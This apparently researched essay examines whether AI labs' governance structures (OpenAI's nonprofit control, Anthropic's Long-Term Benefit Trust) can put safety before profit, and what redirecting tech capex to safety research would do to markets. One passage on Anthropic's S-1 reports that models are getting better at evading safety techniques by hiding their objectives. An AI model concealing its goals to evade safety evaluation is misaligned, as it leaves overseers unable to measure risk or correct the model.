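### Who can put safety before profit at OpenAI?

Donors would have less to give if their wealth fell, but investors could also weaken safety work while AI companies' valuations are high. Under pressure from investors, a lab might release a model early to meet a sales target, or move researchers from safety to products. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual corporate structures that are supposed to prevent this.

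OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap. The company became a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors.

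The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the plan with conditions. On safety questions, directors must consider OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a model's release.

These powers are strong on paper, but the nonprofit also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If the committee stops a release and OpenAI's value falls by 10%, the nonprofit's $130 billion stake loses $13 billion, about half of what it has promised for work on diseases and AI resilience. A director could honestly believe that releasing the model would do more good.

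OpenAI's board has also struggled to use its power. It fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with its members. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The reasons for the firing are still disputed, so this isn't clearly a case of profit being put ahead of safety. But investors' pressure mattered even though they had no vote on who ran OpenAI. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

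The 2025 conditions could also change. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a trust so that people without a financial stake would choose most of the board. The original aim was to commit the company to safety while still allowing profits for investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust's shares carry no right to Anthropic's profits, so its trustees avoid the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest.

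The Trust appoints four of the seven directors and can stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The founders choose the other three through a special share. However, the Trust's majority is weaker than it looks.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that for one of the Trust's four board seats, if the Trust picks a new director or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide. Without that seat, the Trust has three of seven directors, so employees could decide who holds the majority. Many of them own a lot of Anthropic stock. The 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

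One of the Trust's board seats was empty in October 2026, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the listing.

A large enough majority of investors can end the Trust, according to a paper that Fortune described in June. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't check how large the majority must be or whether the listing changed the rule.

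In October, Anthropic's trustees were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz, a critic who follows the company closely, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may have to rely on Anthropic's researchers to judge whether a model is dangerous.

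These weaknesses mainly give power to founders and employees, and little direct power to ordinary investors, since the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Founders and employees chose to work at a company that talks constantly about safety, but they would also lose the most money if a safety decision made the shares collapse. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem. It asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Fortune (2026).

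The legal duty to the public is also hard to enforce. Ortutay reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a listed company for failing to balance its duties, and they must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by an unsafe model couldn't sue under that law.

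The structure is still useful because it protects directors who want to be careful. In an ordinary company, shareholders could sue directors for giving up a large profit without a business reason. Anthropic's directors can answer that the law requires them to consider the public too.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's S-1 contains about 94 pages of risks, some of which concern a direct conflict between safety and profit. Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, but it also admits that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

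Anthropic also warns that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company may therefore get worse at measuring whether its models are safe. That would make commercial pressure more dangerous, because a team can justify a delay more easily with clear evidence of a problem than with a vague suspicion.

Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

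Companies list risks partly so that investors can't later claim nobody told them, so these warnings are not promises about what Anthropic will do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's accounts suggest it could survive at least one. A model delay that cut third-quarter revenue by 10% would have cost the company $1.7 billion in sales, less than 1% of the cash it had after the listing.

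A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70.7 billion in a single year, whether or not it has a new model to sell. Mills notes that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and cut off Anthropic's access to computing power. These contracts may put more pressure on safety decisions than shareholders do, because shareholders have few votes.

### When companies paid for safety, and when they cut it

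The clearest recent case of a lab accepting harm to its business is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

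The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small next to Anthropic's revenue. The larger risk was that other customers would leave. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection. Its revenue has still grown very quickly, so the case shows that Anthropic would accept a serious risk, but doesn't show whether it would accept a large, lasting loss.

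That same month, Anthropic weakened a different commitment, a promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The February 2026 version replaced that promise with published goals that the company grades itself on, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Between the two versions, Anthropic's valuation rose from around $4 billion to $380 billion.

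Higher stakes may have made the promise harder to keep, but the timing doesn't prove that investors wanted it dropped. A lab can also argue that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. This race problem, from the BIS model, would exist even if Anthropic had no outside shareholders.

OpenAI made the best-known cut to safety research. In July 2023, it created a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. People familiar with the team later said it never received that much. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

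OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other teams, so not all of the work necessarily stopped. OpenAI's investors also didn't publicly demand the change. The team was competing for scarce chips with products that brought in money, and that competition can lead a lab to neglect safety even if no investor tells it to.

### Would a bust slow the race or weaken safety work?

Some people who worry about advanced AI might welcome a bust. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so labs with less money would train fewer of them. Safety researchers would have more time to understand existing models before stronger ones arrived, and companies might feel less pressure to release a model before their rivals.

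The first part of this argument is plausible, since a lab short of money would probably cut training before it stopped serving paying customers. But the last technology downturn didn't slow the race. The Nasdaq fell by about a third in 2022, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in the company two months later. Frontier models were much cheaper then, so a bust could have a larger effect now, though nobody has yet seen that happen.

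There is better evidence that companies cut safety-related staff when money is short. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter laid off most of its AI ethics team that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company with borrowed money. Microsoft removed its ethics and society team in early 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

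Those teams mostly worked on fairness and the social effects of products, so they are an imperfect guide to research on controlling advanced AI. A frontier lab also needs some safety work to keep its customers and satisfy regulators. The research most at risk is work that won't help sell a model for years, such as studying how to control systems that don't exist yet.

A bust could slow the AI race and weaken safety work at the same time. For example, a lab might spend $10 billion a year, including $500 million on safety. If it cut its total budget by 40% and its safety budget by 60%, it would spend $6 billion, including $200 million on safety. Its models would improve more slowly, but safety's share of the budget would fall from 5% to about 3.3%. Whether that would make AI safer depends on how much of the old safety work was useful and what rivals do.

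Rivals may not slow down equally. Google DeepMind could keep going with money from search advertising while OpenAI struggled to raise funds. A lab that had fallen behind might then release a model with less testing because it urgently needed the revenue. A fall in American share prices would also affect Chinese labs less.

Safety groups with cash would benefit in some ways from an AI bust, because chip rental prices would probably fall and researchers who had lost jobs at labs would be easier to hire. If a nonprofit's grants fell by 30% and computing became 50% cheaper, the nonprofit could run more experiments, though it might have fewer people to design them. Donors who had sold some of their AI shares before the bust could pay those researchers' salaries.

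## What would redirecting investment to safety research do to markets?

Moving 1% of the big technology companies' planned investment into AI safety research would hardly affect markets. Suddenly moving a third of it could bankrupt suppliers and start a sell-off. Between those extremes, the effect depends mainly on how quickly the money moves, how much of it is still spent on computing power, and how investors expect the change to affect future profits.

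No published study estimates how redirecting investment to safety research would affect markets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest, but it examines how a lab should divide its computing power and leaves out any change in investment. The best evidence on share prices comes from a few days in 2026 when investors reacted to calls to slow AI development. The other estimates here are calculated from assumptions.

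### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal for redirecting investment is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

That request covers research budgets, not capex. Taking a third of capex would be a far more drastic step.

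| Proposal | Amount | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets |
| OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, 2023 | 20% | Computing power OpenAI had secured by then |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A minimum share | A lab's computing power |
| Charles Jones's estimate, 2025 | 15.8% in the main case | GDP |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | |

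The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about advanced AI, also wants a minimum share of computing power to go to customers, according to Gan. Its plan would require labs to do the safety research transparently.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, deals with oversight, not research spending. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

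The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If each of the six companies spent $100 million a year on the commitments, the $600 million total would be less than 0.1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Congress could eventually make audits compulsory. Rep. Obernolte's office published a draft bill in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on audits by independent organizations.

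A levy would raise more money. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but doesn't propose a rate. If the four companies spend $555 billion of their capex on equipment, a 1% levy on that equipment would raise about $5.6 billion. Raising $74 billion would take a levy of about 13%. While chips are scarce, chip makers would probably bear much of the cost, because they already charge about as much as their customers will pay.

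### How much spending could the risk justify?

US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses that figure to calculate that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is about two decades away, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be reasonable, provided the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

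Jones then builds a model in which people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to make extinction less likely. At the best level of spending:

*share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values, effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

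Jones's full calculation gives a much higher answer. It assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, that unlimited spending could halve this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
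|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero. Jones's rough test multiplies the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to remove the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1, and here it is 3. If spending could remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

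Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but it was zero in a third.

The US economy produces about $31.5 trillion a year, so even 1% of GDP would be $315 billion, more than a third of the four companies' capex. But Jones's figures cover any spending that lowers the risk, not just research, and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes. The model also assumes that money works equally well however quickly people spend it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, called Jones's paper "admirably bold" but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs.

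The case for spending more doesn't require strong views about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's main case likewise counts only people alive today. Both arguments are about what society should spend, and they don't give a company's shareholders a reason to fund it themselves.

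### Moving 1%, 10% or a third

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026. Suppose every dollar they redirect would otherwise have gone to data centers, three quarters of it for equipment and a quarter for buildings. Equipment makers keep 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, and investors value them at 25 times their yearly profit. The 40 cents is a guess at an average, since Nvidia keeps more and companies that assemble servers keep much less.

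| | 1% | 10% | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved to safety research | $7.4bn | $74bn | $247bn |
| Lost equipment orders | $5.6bn | $55.5bn | $185bn |
| Lost building work | $1.9bn | $18.5bn | $62bn |
| Equipment makers' lost profit in a year | $2.2bn | $22bn | $74bn |
| Fall in their market value if orders never return | $56bn | $555bn | $1.85tn |
| The same fall if half the money still buys computing | $28bn | $278bn | $925bn |

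The fall in share prices would depend much more on whether investors expect the orders to return than on the lost orders themselves. In the 10% case, equipment makers lose about $22 billion of profit in a year. If investors were sure that the orders would return the next year, the makers' shares should fall by about the same amount in total. If they decided that the orders would never return, the shares would fall by $555 billion, close to what Nvidia lost in a day after DeepSeek's release.

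**The hyperscalers' profits** would fall too, even though the companies would spend no more cash. They spread the cost of equipment over about six years and of buildings over perhaps 20, so $74 billion of new data centers adds only about $10 billion to the first year's costs. Accounting rules generally treat research as an immediate cost, so moving the $74 billion to research would lower that year's reported pre-tax profit by about $64 billion. The difference would shrink in later years because the companies would have less equipment to write off.

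**Their revenue** would grow more slowly because they would have fewer data centers. By the payback rule, $74 billion of data centers would have to earn about $33 billion a year to be worthwhile. The companies would give up whatever those data centers would have earned. Even a bad data center usually returns part of its cost, while safety research may return nothing to the company that funds it.

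Debt payments are the main danger for smaller suppliers. A hypothetical server maker that sells only to the four companies might have $1 billion of revenue, $300 million of fixed costs, $500 million of costs that vary with sales, and $80 million of interest to pay.

- If orders fall by 1%, it has $195 million left for interest.
- If they fall by 10%, it has $150 million.
- If they fall by a third, it has only $33 million and can't pay.

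The hyperscalers would still owe the same interest on their existing bonds, and most could easily pay it, but they would find it harder to borrow for research than for construction. A lender can take over a data center and collect its rent, but it can't recover its money by selling an unfinished research project. The SPV that borrowed for Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, couldn't simply spend its bondholders' money on safety researchers. Companies would probably have to fund the research with their own cash, and Alphabet and Meta are already spending more than they bring in.

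### When half the money still buys computing

Safety researchers need chips too. If half of the redirected money paid for new data centers with the same mix of equipment and buildings, suppliers would lose half as much. In the one-third case, the server maker's sales would fall by a sixth. It would have $117 million left, enough to pay its interest.

The loss could be smaller still. If researchers used existing buildings and spent the whole half on equipment, equipment makers would lose 75 cents of orders for every dollar redirected and get 50 cents back. Their net loss would be 25 cents, a third of the original loss, but construction firms would get none of the money back.

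If hyperscalers gave the money to outside groups, some of it would return as rent for computing power, much as in the circular deals between suppliers and labs. Investors would be right to ignore this revenue when judging demand for AI, because the hyperscalers' customers might never pay for the work these groups do.

Redirecting money from data centers to safety research would affect countries differently. If 60% of a data center's cost goes to imported servers, spending $74 billion on construction adds only about $30 billion to US GDP. Spending $74 billion on American researchers could add as much as the full $74 billion, since research counts as investment in national accounts. The gain would be smaller if the researchers came from other American jobs.

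### How much could safety researchers use?

The 1% case would provide about four times the $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026, the 10% case about 40 times, and the one-third case nearly 140 times.

Safety research would run short of people before it ran short of ideas. By informal counts, roughly a thousand people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. At $1 million a year each, including computing, $7.4 billion would pay for 7,400 people. If the field doubled every year, it would have about 2,000 people in 2026 and could reach 7,400 about two years later. Reaching the 74,000 people in the 10% case would take more than five years from 2026, and reaching 247,000 would take seven. Even the first target would be difficult, because new researchers need experienced ones to train them.

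Sudden growth in research funding can cause problems, as it did in US medical research. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, when the field already had tens of thousands of researchers. Universities hired more scientists and built more laboratories, and then the budget stopped growing. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from around 30% to around 20% within a few years.

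Money spent too quickly on safety would mostly raise salaries or pay for existing work under a new name. If a lab moves a $5 million team from products to safety and doubles everyone's pay, its safety budget rises by $10 million, but the team is no larger. Companies would be especially tempted to relabel work if they had to meet a target.

Safety research could spend much more on computing than on hiring, because AI models already do some of the research. If each human researcher supervised AI systems that used $9 million of computing a year, the total cost per person would be $10 million, and the 10% case would need only 7,400 people. But 90% of the money would still buy computing, so suppliers would lose little revenue. The largest sums that safety research could realistically use in the next few years would therefore also do the least damage to chip makers.

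### Moving research budgets instead of cutting construction

A lab can do more safety research by moving chips from work on stronger models, without canceling any chip orders. This is closer to what Bengio and colleagues proposed.

Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, although the estimate relies on rough labels for a single week. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget on something other than serving paying customers. At that rate, about $7.2 billion of the $9.9 billion it spent in the third quarter would have gone to research and other internal work. Raising safety's share of that from 6% (about $0.4 billion) to a third ($2.4 billion) would take up to $2 billion a quarter, or about $8 billion a year, from other research. These are rough upper figures, because the $7.2 billion includes the cost of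 serving free users.

That is slightly more than the 1% case, but Anthropic would pay its suppliers as much as before. Its investors would mainly worry about how long its next model would be delayed.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. It starts with a lab that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. At that split, the lab would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts. In one version, the lab raises safety's share to 14.3% by taking computing power from the stronger models. This delays them by just over a month and lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 55%. Gan chose the 75% as a starting assumption, so the figures can be used to compare ways of dividing computing power but not to predict the danger.

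Customers could give up the computing power instead. New models would then arrive on time, but the lab would lose sales immediately. Gan finds that society loses less under this option when the lab can quickly give customers the chips it no longer needs for research. Society loses more than under the alternative when research already takes more than about 64% of computing, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may.

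Some safety work also helps build better models, which would shorten the delay. An auditor would find it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart. The White House accord doesn't require companies to devote a set share of their computing to safety, so its auditors may never have to make that distinction.

### One company or all of them

If only one company redirects money, suppliers may lose almost nothing. If Meta moved a tenth of its planned spending, or up to $14.5 billion, Amazon or Microsoft could buy most of what Meta no longer wanted, as long as chips were scarce. Meta's own shareholders would bear the cost, because its rivals would have more computing power.

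In the contest with a prize of 100 and five equal companies, each company spends 16 and makes a profit of 4. If one moves a tenth of its spending to safety research, its share of the prize falls and its profit drops to about 2.4. If all five do the same, each still wins 20, spends 16 in total and makes a profit of 4, because they fund the safety research with money that had only canceled out their rivals' spending. In reality the prize would probably shrink somewhat, because customers would have less computing power to buy.

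Companies can't easily agree among themselves to redirect investment to safety research. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so they might need a government to require or permit the change. An American rule wouldn't cover Chinese companies. Each company would also have good reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work while its rivals did actual safety research.

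### Gradually or all at once

If their budgets keep growing, the four companies could redirect a lot of money without cutting construction. If they invest $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and redirect a tenth, they would still spend $900 billion on construction, about 22% more than in 2026. Redirecting a third would leave $667 billion, about 10% less than in 2026.

A slower plan would do even less harm. If total budgets grew by 10% a year and safety's share rose evenly to a third over ten years, construction spending would still grow by 5–6% a year. Suppliers could plan for this, and safety groups would have time to train people.

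Share prices could still fall immediately, since they depend on the growth investors expect. A chip maker whose share price is based on 30% growth will disappoint its shareholders if it grows only 6%, even if its factories stay busy.

Sudden changes also conflict with existing purchase commitments and leases. If Microsoft redirected money it had already promised to a landlord, it would have to pay both the landlord and the researchers. Redirecting money it had not yet committed would be safer.

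### How investors reacted to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development on safety grounds, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. He made the call over a weekend, and on Monday, September 14, as investors considered the possibility of a slower AI race, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 10.7%, and South Korea's main share index fell 3.3%.

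The damage was limited to AI companies and their suppliers. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell. Software companies that AI had threatened did well, with Autodesk up 7.8% and Adobe up 5.3%.

Intel and AMD fell by 5–6% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 1–2%, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that hyperscalers could stop building, keep earning money from their existing data centers and end up with more cash. They wouldn't have that extra cash if they had to spend the savings on safety research, so their shares could do worse after a redirection than after a cut in investment alone.

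Several other events make the day hard to interpret. Oil prices had risen sharply, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5%. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Altman had also said OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list its shares, which could explain much of SoftBank's fall. But oil and interest rates affect most companies, so they don't easily explain why chip makers fell while software companies rose.

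The fall also reflected only the possibility of a slowdown. Luria noted that the labs hadn't announced a halt to training and doubted that they were slowing down. Nobody knows how likely investors thought a slowdown was, but if they saw a one-in-ten chance and Nvidia fell 3.4% as a result, a certain slowdown would imply a fall of about 34%.

Some analysts thought a slowdown would do little harm to chip makers. Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, other developers would use the time to catch up. The research firm Bernstein said that a slowdown was not a pause and that demand for AI chips came more from running models than from training them, according to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Bernstein's point about demand is weaker for the labs themselves. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half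 of 2026, so cutting its research could remove a lot of demand.

### The pauses and the forced withdrawal

Actual pauses provide less evidence than the September calls. In August, OpenAI stopped some training runs over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). OpenAI has no listed shares, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on its suppliers.

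OpenAI paused training again in late September after an incident with autonomous software agents. The news was public by Saturday, September 26, when *OpenAI stoppt Training von KI-Modell Astra für zwei Wochen* (2026) appeared. Most US shares fell the following Wednesday, but ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (2026) attributed this to a strong economy, which can keep interest rates high. Bond markets had already unsettled investors the week before. It is therefore impossible to separate any effect of the pause from the effects of ordinary market news.

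Investors can also learn little about a permanent change in spending from a two-week pause. OpenAI still had to pay for its computing contracts, and its suppliers had no reason to expect fewer orders.

In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on July 1, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. Its shares weren't listed until November, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted. Amazon and Google owned large stakes, but their other businesses are so big that their share prices would be a poor guide. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the following quarter, more than in the first half of the year. The withdrawal didn't ruin its sales, though Anthropic may have lost some customers.

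Disappointing revenue seems to worry investors at least as much as safety does. On October 8, chip shares and the Nasdaq fell after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion below expectations, according to IT-Times' *OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia had fallen nearly 8% by the afternoon of December 4, more than twice its loss on September 14. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes the fall to a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and another that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. Because the two reports appeared together, the fall can't be attributed to the revenue news alone.

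### Would it prevent a crash or start one?

Redirecting money could make a later crash less severe. If the BIS model is right, roughly a third of the companies' spending is excess, which is about the share redirected in the largest case. Companies that built less now would have fewer chips to sell at low prices later, and their lenders would have less money at risk.

But a rule that takes the same share from every company wouldn't necessarily stop the worst projects. Microsoft might give up a data center with customers waiting for it, while a heavily indebted developer finished one that nobody needed. The model also doesn't imply that the excess should go to safety research, and shareholders would prefer to have the money back.

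Investors would have a financial reason to support safety research if it prevented accidents. Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the plane. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A serious AI accident could similarly lead governments to restrict AI products, including those of companies not involved in the accident.

Suppose such an accident would cost AI companies and their investors $1 trillion. Spending $7.4 billion on safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an accident by 0.74 percentage points. Spending $74 billion would have to lower it by 7.4 points, and $247 billion by almost 25, which is impossible if the chance was only 10%. This counts only investors' losses, and a catastrophe that killed many people would justify far more spending, as Jones's calculation shows.

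The argument against a large, sudden shift is that it could cause the disappointment it is meant to prevent. If the four largest customers announced that they would move a third of their construction money to safety research, lenders might stop refinancing weaker borrowers before researchers had spent any of it. The researchers could then lose funding too, because many of their donors' wealth depends on the same share prices.

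Shifting 1%, or gradually shifting 10% out of future growth, would carry much less of this danger. Either could still alarm investors if they took it as a sign that a lab had found a serious problem with its models. Their shares would then probably fall even if the lab spent nothing more on safety.
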